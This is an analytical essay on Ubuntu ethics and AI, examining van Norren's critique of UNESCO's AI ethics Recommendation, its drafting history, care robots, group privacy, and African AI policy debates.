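A family might get a robot to care for an 84-year-old woman who lives with her daughter and grandson. The robot could lift her out of bed, wash her, remind her to take her medicine and talk with her in the evening. That would cover all the tasks involved, but on van Norren's account care is also an exchange of Ntu, which a robot doesn't have.

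The grandmother loses touch and company, and the grandson loses her experience and the practice in caring for an elder that would help him become a person in the moral sense. Van Norren quotes a proverb that elders see more sitting down than the young do on their toes. She thinks the whole society also loses when this happens in many homes. Dementia would not change her view, because Ramose finds meaning in illness as well. Readers who doubt that Ntu exists can accept most of this, since the loss of company and lessons does not depend on it.

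How much the family loses depends on the task and on how they use the time they gain. In the journal abstract, van Norren allows that AI may help, because Ubuntu encourages care from the home and community. A lifting aid may let a daughter with a bad back keep her elderly mother at home, and the mother may prefer being washed by a machine to being washed by her grandson. Evening conversation is the task most worth keeping for people, although if the daughter works until nine and the grandson is out, the mother would be alone without the robot. Van Norren worries that an aid introduced as a supplement will gradually replace people under economic pressure. In Wits University's *Can Ubuntu survive the age of AI?* (2026), Rennie Naidoo, a professor of information systems, similarly asks what humanlike AI may displace in a society that values presence and obligation.

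Van Norren does not discuss which relative would care for an elder. In many families it would be the daughter, and praise for the deeper meaning of care can be used to keep her working unpaid. According to Afrika Techno Policy, Mensah and van Wynsberghe argue in *Sustainable AI Meets Feminist African Ethics* (2025) that patriarchal readings of Ubuntu can reproduce the marginalisation of women. Co-Liberative Computing's *Reading Feminist AI From the Global South* reports that they also argue African women bear much of the harm from AI through mining, electronic waste, illness and unpaid labour. Mensah and van Wynsberghe want to rework Ubuntu, not discard it. Van Norren's premise that caring for elders makes people more fully human could help them, since it gives sons as much reason to provide care as daughters.

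Now suppose the grandmother tells the robot about a lump in her breast and asks it to keep this from the family, because she fears they will spend the grandson's school money on treatment. Van Norren's principle of openness to the group would favour telling them, and they have a real interest in knowing, since they arrange her care and would have to live with the consequences of her silence. But she is keeping the secret to protect her grandson, which Ubuntu should also respect, so openness to the group conflicts here with care for the group.

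Van Norren wants communities to have more protection from outsiders than individual consent provides. She calls this group privacy, the protection of information about a community as a whole. COMEST's list has no separate principle on privacy. The robot's recordings also contain the daughter's voice and the grandson's habits, so the grandmother alone should not be able to sign them over to the manufacturer. An insurer could combine recordings from many homes, even with the names removed, and use them to raise prices for the whole neighbourhood. Afrika Techno Policy describes this as one of the few areas where Ubuntu and other relational theories really change the analysis, because they challenge the assumption that one person's consent can justify the use of data about many.

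Group privacy does not protect the grandmother from her own relatives, however. The problem is worse for a daughter whose husband beats her and who has told only the robot. If the eldest man decides what the family may know, openness mostly benefits him. A workable rule might let relatives know what they need to give care, leave other secrets to the individual, and require both the individual's and the household's consent before data goes to a company. Van Norren could accept this, since her table also mentions individual autonomy, but she would have to concede that the individual sometimes comes before the group.

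### Written rules and learned ethics

Van Norren does not want to rely on written principles alone. UNESCO's guidelines are non-binding, so she doubts that everyone will apply them. She also quotes Black's remark that critics find rule-based intelligent systems unreliable in the real world. But Black is discussing rules inside software, while UNESCO's guidelines address governments. A better way of programming may help with unreliable software, but it won't make governments follow the guidelines.

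Van Norren proposes combining rules from above with deep learning from examples. In the journal abstract, she calls for "intercultural deep learning algorithms" because rules alone may hamper diversity. The care robot might, for instance, have a fixed rule against sending medical data to outsiders and learn from examples how to address an elder. She gives the idea one paragraph in the working paper, where she names care and the position of elders as possible uses. She does not specify who would supply the examples, who would judge the results, or what should happen when examples from two cultures conflict. She does acknowledge, again following Black, that training machines through their mistakes is difficult.

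Developers have since found ways to combine the two. In *Beyond Preferences* (2026), researchers derived written principles from people's reasons and values. They used these to criticise and revise the answers of Mistral-7B, a small open model, then trained it further on AI-generated judgments of which answers were better, so the rules shaped what the model learned. The researchers used 100 provocative prompts to compare it with a version trained on a different set of principles. They judged the 200 answers themselves rather than showing them to survey participants, because several of the prompts were highly toxic.

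*An Ubuntu-Guided Large Language Model Framework for Cognitive Behavioral Mental Health Dialogue* (2026) describes an experiment with an assistant for cognitive behavioural therapy, a talking treatment that helps people change unhelpful thoughts and habits. When the assistant suggested activities, it consistently encouraged social contact, spiritual life and participation in the community. When it helped users re-examine their thoughts, it often drew on their relationships. The researchers still saw room to deepen the communal framing and strengthen collective responsibility, which are close to the core of Ubuntu. So developers can steer a model's advice towards Ubuntu, at least in one well-defined task. The study analysed the assistant's replies, so it cannot show whether patients recover better or whether their communities would recognise the advice as their own.

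Simpler methods achieve less. *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* (2026) describes an earlier evaluation in which researchers told GPT models which nationality to adopt. In the later versions, this brought answers closer to local survey data for 71 to 81 per cent of countries, but a Western default remained. *Geometric Representations of African Languages* (2026) deals with steering a model towards African content. Its dataset covers cities, languages, foods and landmarks, and the experiments cost only about 1,000 dollars. Money is therefore not the main obstacle, but getting a model to mention African food more often does not teach it an ethic of sharing food.

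Data from people is harder to get. *PLURAL* (2026), which presents a dataset for aligning models with values around the world, set out to train a separate add-on for each country. It rejected an earlier international dataset, PRISM, as a point of comparison, partly because PRISM had so few respondents outside the West: nine from India, one from Brazil and none from Zimbabwe, where Ramose published the book on Ubuntu that van Norren relies on most.

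## UNESCO's Recommendation and the debate since 2021

Van Norren wrote her Ubuntu principles in response to a preparatory study. The Recommendation went through much more drafting before governments adopted it, almost three years after that study. UNESCO's director-general appointed 24 independent experts in March 2020. They elected Emma Ruttkamp-Bloem as chair, according to Engineering News' *South African professor elected to chair Unesco expert group on AI*. The experts met online because of the pandemic and finished a first version in about six weeks. A consultation from June to August 2020 drew more than 800 online responses, about a thousand participants in meetings and workshops, and over 50,000 comments, according to UNESCO's *First Draft of the Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2020).

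Governments then negotiated the text. UNESCO's *Final Report by the Rapporteur of the Intergovernmental Meeting of Experts* (2021) records that 48 member states submitted written comments and that participants from 102 attended negotiating sessions in April and June 2021. Between the sessions, delegates spent more than 40 hours on over 300 amendments. UNESCO's General Conference adopted the Recommendation on 23 November 2021; according to UNESCO, 193 member states did so by acclamation.

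Van Norren is not known to have taken part in the drafting. Her post as coordinator of Dutch UNESCO affairs ended in 2020, the year the experts began their work. The Netherlands helped pay for the April 2021 session, but that is not evidence that she contributed to the text. In the working paper, she writes that it is unknown how far South Africa raised Ubuntu in UNESCO's discussions on AI.

### How Ubuntu got into the text

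Ruttkamp-Bloem told the Rathenau Instituut that the experts had created a new value, at first called "living in harmony", from African, Latin American and Asian ideas. The African contribution was Ubuntu, which she explained as meaning that if she denies another person's dignity, she denies her own. The idea of harmonious coexistence with nature came from Latin America and Asia.

The official record supports van Norren on Ubuntu. During the negotiations, the United Kingdom asked for the source of paragraph 23, which describes human interconnection. The rapporteur explained in the UNESCO report that Ubuntu inspired the paragraph, citing Moeketsi Letseka, John Mbiti and Mogobe Ramose. The report therefore named van Norren's own mentor eighteen months before her journal article came out. But this does not show that the South African government raised Ubuntu, because Ruttkamp-Bloem sat as an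 independent expert.

Accounts differ on how many Africans were in the group. Yilma (2025), in *Ethics of AI in Africa*, counts six, citing UNESCO's list of members. Ruttkamp-Bloem spoke of "four experts from each region in Africa", which taken literally would fill most of the 24 seats. She probably meant four from UNESCO's Africa region, since UNESCO sorts its member states into six regional groups and an even spread gives four experts each. UNESCO places North African countries in its Arab group, so two North Africans would bring the total to six. Either number is a clear change from earlier guidelines, which Ruttkamp-Bloem recalled as having at most one African representative.

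The experts' first draft was open to public comment from June 2020, half a year before the conference for which van Norren wrote her working paper. In it she analysed COMEST's study but did not discuss the drafts. The abstract of *The ethics of artificial intelligence, UNESCO and the African Ubuntu perspective* still describes the expert inputs to UNESCO's work as largely centred on Western principles. This value is an exception, though the description may fit most of the text.

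### What governments changed

The wording of the value changed considerably during drafting. The table starts with UNESCO's *First Version of a Draft Text of a Recommendation* (2020), which is the experts' text of May 2020, and with their revision that September. The last column covers both UNESCO's *Draft Text of the Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2021), dated 25 June 2021, and paragraphs 22 to 24 of the adopted text, UNESCO's *Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2022), because the two differ only in punctuation for this value.

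| | May 2020 | September 2020 | June and November 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name | Living in harmony | Living in harmony and peace | Living in peaceful, just and interconnected societies |
| Who is interconnected | All humans | All living creatures, with each other and with nature | All living creatures, with each other and with nature |
| The "greater whole" | "diminished when others are diminished in any way" | "diminished when others are diminished in any way" | "thrives when all its constituent parts are enabled to thrive" |
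| Relations to seek | Avoidance of conflict and violence | Solidarity, "tending towards consensus with others" | Solidarity, "tending towards care for others" |
| What AI should not undermine | Human safety | Human safety | Freedom, autonomous decision-making, and the safety of people and communities |
| Harm to "humankind as a collective" | Mentioned | Mentioned | Dropped |

The Recommendation kept interconnection and solidarity but dropped the line closest to Ubuntu. Desmond Tutu used almost the same words in *No Future Without Forgiveness* (1999), where he wrote that a person with Ubuntu knows that they belong to a greater whole and are diminished when others are. That wording implies that an injury to a stranger also injures me. The replacement, that society thrives when all its members do, is weaker because someone who sees society as a sum of individuals can easily agree with it.

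Some of the other changes fit Ubuntu and others do not. "Care", which is central to van Norren's account of how people gain moral personhood, replaced "consensus", which she names as Ubuntu's alternative to representative democracy. Communities gained protection alongside individuals. But "harmony" and the collective disappeared, and autonomous decision-making was added.

The adopted text does not use the word Ubuntu, so a reader would need the rapporteur's report to learn where paragraph 23 came from. Van Norren's complaint of epistemic injustice is about credit, and UNESCO used an African idea without naming it. It did not name the philosophical sources of human dignity either, though most readers in Europe would recognise those without help.

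### Which of her criticisms still apply

Under paragraph 65 of the Recommendation, governments should consider local customs and religious traditions, but human rights take precedence. Iran and Russia tried to delete the reference to precedence. Russia also wanted to delete the reference to customs and traditions, so it is hard to see its objection as a defence of local ethics. The episode shows a risk in van Norren's proposal to widen the vocabulary of rights, since governments that want weaker rights could use the wider vocabulary to argue for them.

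Van Norren's call for group privacy applies more strongly to the adopted text than to the experts' draft. In September 2020 the experts wanted privacy protected "both at the personal and collective level", but those words were gone by June 2021. The adopted text has only a narrower clause, in paragraph 47, about respecting Indigenous Peoples' self-governance of their data. That clause would do little to help a neighbourhood if an insurer used its combined recordings to raise prices.

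She had also objected that COMEST did not ask who benefits from AI. The experts' September draft addressed her objection fairly directly by stating that fairness "implies sharing benefits of AI technologies", from the local level to the international. In the adopted paragraph 28, the benefits should be "available and accessible to all". A company that builds a translation service from recordings of isiXhosa speakers could meet this by letting them use it, without paying them anything. The rich countries' "obligation of solidarity" towards the least advanced became a "responsibility". The adopted preamble also dropped a warning against letting only commercial interests and competition guide AI strategies, and a separate mention of Article 27 of the Universal Declaration, on sharing the benefits of science.

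On other points UNESCO moved towards her:

- She objected that COMEST's principle of autonomy ignored the group. Human oversight in the Recommendation includes "inclusive public oversight", and its ethical framework should give societies a basis for accepting or rejecting AI.
- She found it unclear whether COMEST's "flourishing" meant that of individuals or of society. Paragraph 14 leaves the definition of quality of life to individuals or groups, within the limits of human rights.
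- COMEST weighed the benefits of AI against environmental damage. The Recommendation makes the flourishing of ecosystems a value of its own and includes the interests of future generations among its aims, though it has no place for ancestors.
- She wanted developers to draw on several cultures' ethics. Paragraph 82 encourages research into how specific ethical frameworks apply in specific cultures, and into technology that fits them.

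UNESCO also shares van Norren's conclusion that machines should not be persons, at least in law. Paragraph 68 rules out legal personality for AI systems so that responsibility always rests with people or existing legal entities. Governments could agree on this without taking a view on Ntu. Japan stated for the record that it did not want to close the discussion.

Her doubt about compliance remains. States apply the Recommendation "on a voluntary basis", a phrase that the experts' September draft did not contain.

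### Ubuntu in African AI policy

If Ubuntu belongs in global rules, one would expect African governments to use it in their own. Kinfe Yilma, of the University of Leeds, tested this by examining five national AI strategies, which he describes as the only African ones published in English at the time of writing:

- Mauritius (2018) called for a code of ethics but did not set one out. Its drafters mainly took OECD countries as their benchmark.
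- Egypt (2019) left ethics to a charter of 2023, which interprets guidelines such as those of UNESCO, the OECD and the European Union. The charter presents Egypt as the first Arab or African country to adhere to the OECD's principles.
- Ghana (2022) planned to review and distribute international guidelines, again including the OECD's and UNESCO's.
- Benin (2023) wanted legislation to consider a list of concepts that includes people, the planet, prosperity, peace and solidarity.
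- Rwanda (2023) promised practical guidelines and did not refer to any indigenous ethics, although some scholars consider Ubuntu prominent there.

Yilma finds Ubuntu only in Benin's strategy, and only indirectly. Even that link may be overstated, because Benin's drafters could have taken the terms "people", "planet", "prosperity" and "peace" from the UN's 2030 Agenda, the document that contains the SDGs. They are four of the five headings in its preamble.

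However, none of the five countries in the sample is on the southern African mainland, where Ubuntu has its strongest roots. The absence of Ubuntu from their policies is evidence against calling it the ethics of all Africa, but it is weak evidence about whether southern Africans live by it. Yilma's closest example of a South African AI policy is a 2021 blueprint from Smart Africa, a continental initiative. He finds no trace of Ubuntu in the blueprint, which was led by South Africa and funded by Germany.

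Early in 2024, the African Union's (AU) expert panel on emerging technologies recommended both defining African AI ethics and writing UNESCO's Recommendation into national law or policy. Yilma sees a contradiction between the two, though a country could do both if it treated the Recommendation as a minimum. That July, the AU's foreign ministers adopted a continental AI strategy. It aims to have ethics guidelines adapted to Africa in place by 2030, and says they should respect "values such as Ubuntu, which respects collective community over individuality".

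Yilma quotes this sentence and criticises it at length, arguing that "respect" suggests keeping AI from damaging African values but does not commit anyone to building rules on them. Yet he writes in his conclusion that, apart from Benin's strategy, the national and continental initiatives neither reference nor imply Ubuntu, which his own quotation contradicts. In the abstract he writes, more accurately, that they rarely do. His main finding still holds, because a passing mention gives regulators and companies nothing to apply.

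### Is Ubuntu clear, usable and African?

Yilma thinks policymakers have so little to apply partly because the content of Ubuntu is unclear. Its advocates list solidarity, harmony, hospitality and consensus, broad ideas that other traditions share. In 2021 the African Commission on Human and Peoples' Rights called for AI rules that consider African values. It listed Ubuntu and "communitarian ethos" separately, although Yilma regards Ubuntu as a form of communitarian ethos. He also says that the formula "a person is a person through others" became popular only in the early 1990s. The idea itself is older, and UNESCO's rapporteur took "I am, because we are" from a book by Mbiti dated 1971.

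He is right that the lists are vague, but he asks too much in expecting the values to be unique to Africa. Van Norren argued in 2014 that Ubuntu need not be exclusively African. An ethic can improve global rules by giving more weight to something others also recognise, such as a community's claim to its data.

Yilma's doubt about design is harder to answer. A developer who learns that people become persons through others still does not know what to build. He accepts that engineers can design for values, for example in healthcare, but only if somebody has first made those values specific. The mental health assistant that researchers steered towards Ubuntu shows that this can be done for one narrow task. Dignity was no more specific than Ubuntu before courts and legislators spent decades deciding what it required. Van Norren offers a table of short phrases, so others would still have to do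 nearly all of that work for Ubuntu.

Yilma's third objection is that Ubuntu is not a pan-African ethics and may not even be well established in southern Africa. The philosopher Thaddeus Metz, whom he cites, defines African ethics through ideas that recur among many sub-Saharan societies, which leaves out North Africa. For South Africa, Yilma cites van Norren's own journal article as evidence that Ubuntu was in an early draft of the present constitution but was omitted from the final text. He also points to attacks on African migrants, which are hard to reconcile with a society whose members see themselves in every stranger.

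South African judges have used Ubuntu in their rulings, so it has legal force even though the current constitution has no clause on it. The truth commission is a more serious problem for van Norren. Her working paper presents South Africa's truth and reconciliation process as an official policy that put Ubuntu into practice. Yilma cites a 2017 book by Christian Gade, which found that Ubuntu played no significant role in the process and that the commission made no conscious attempt to use it. The interim constitution of 1993 did invoke Ubuntu in a passage on reconciliation, but van Norren still needs evidence that the idea shaped what the commissioners did.

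An older criticism underlies these disputes, that Ubuntu idealises village life before colonial rule and has little to do with modern cities. Van Norren addresses it in one sentence of the working paper and refers to her 2014 arguments. She conceded then that it is better to claim only that pre-colonial life was based on different ideas, not that it was superior. She also pointed to living thinkers who use Ubuntu to argue for a more humane market economy, which makes it a current idea whatever its past. To the related criticism that African governments ignore Ubuntu, she answered that European governments did not always live up to the Christian and Enlightenment ideals that inspired them.

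This is a good defence of Ubuntu as an ideal. People can take up an old idea for new purposes, and failing to live up to it does not make it wrong. But van Norren also makes a factual claim, that most people in these societies often still hold to their traditional worldviews, and the comparison with Europe does not support that. The comparison also does not answer Yilma's point about content. Europeans often betrayed Enlightenment ideals, but they also turned them into laws that a citizen could cite against the government.

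### After the continental strategy

In *Ubuntu in AI Ethics*, the abstract of an October philosophy seminar, Nyamnjoh (2025) argues that debates on AI often reduce Africa's contribution to a single invocation of Ubuntu, and that applying Ubuntu uncritically risks tokenism. Nyamnjoh wants to explore whether Ubuntu can shape AI ethics and politics in substance. Ruttkamp-Bloem had said in UNESCO's defence that African perspectives usually came in "as some kind of token" but that this had not happened with the Recommendation. The number of African experts involved supports her, but the later loss of the line about being diminished, and of collective privacy, gives some support to Nyamnjoh's worry.

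The African Commission could have supplied the missing detail in a draft study on AI and human rights, which it published for comment in April 2025. The study describes Ubuntu as a framework containing interconnectedness, solidarity, communality and respect, but leaves African states and other "stakeholders" to identify which values AI systems should embody. Yilma notes that it devotes only a few pages to ethics and that the public had one month to respond. He also doubts that "African stakeholders" would include the foreign companies whose systems prompted the complaint.

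These documents present Ubuntu as a value to respect or consider, but they do not include a test that a regulator could use to approve or reject a system. The AU's planned guidelines are the obvious place for such a test. They could, for example, require a company to get a community's agreement before training a model on that community's recorded speech.
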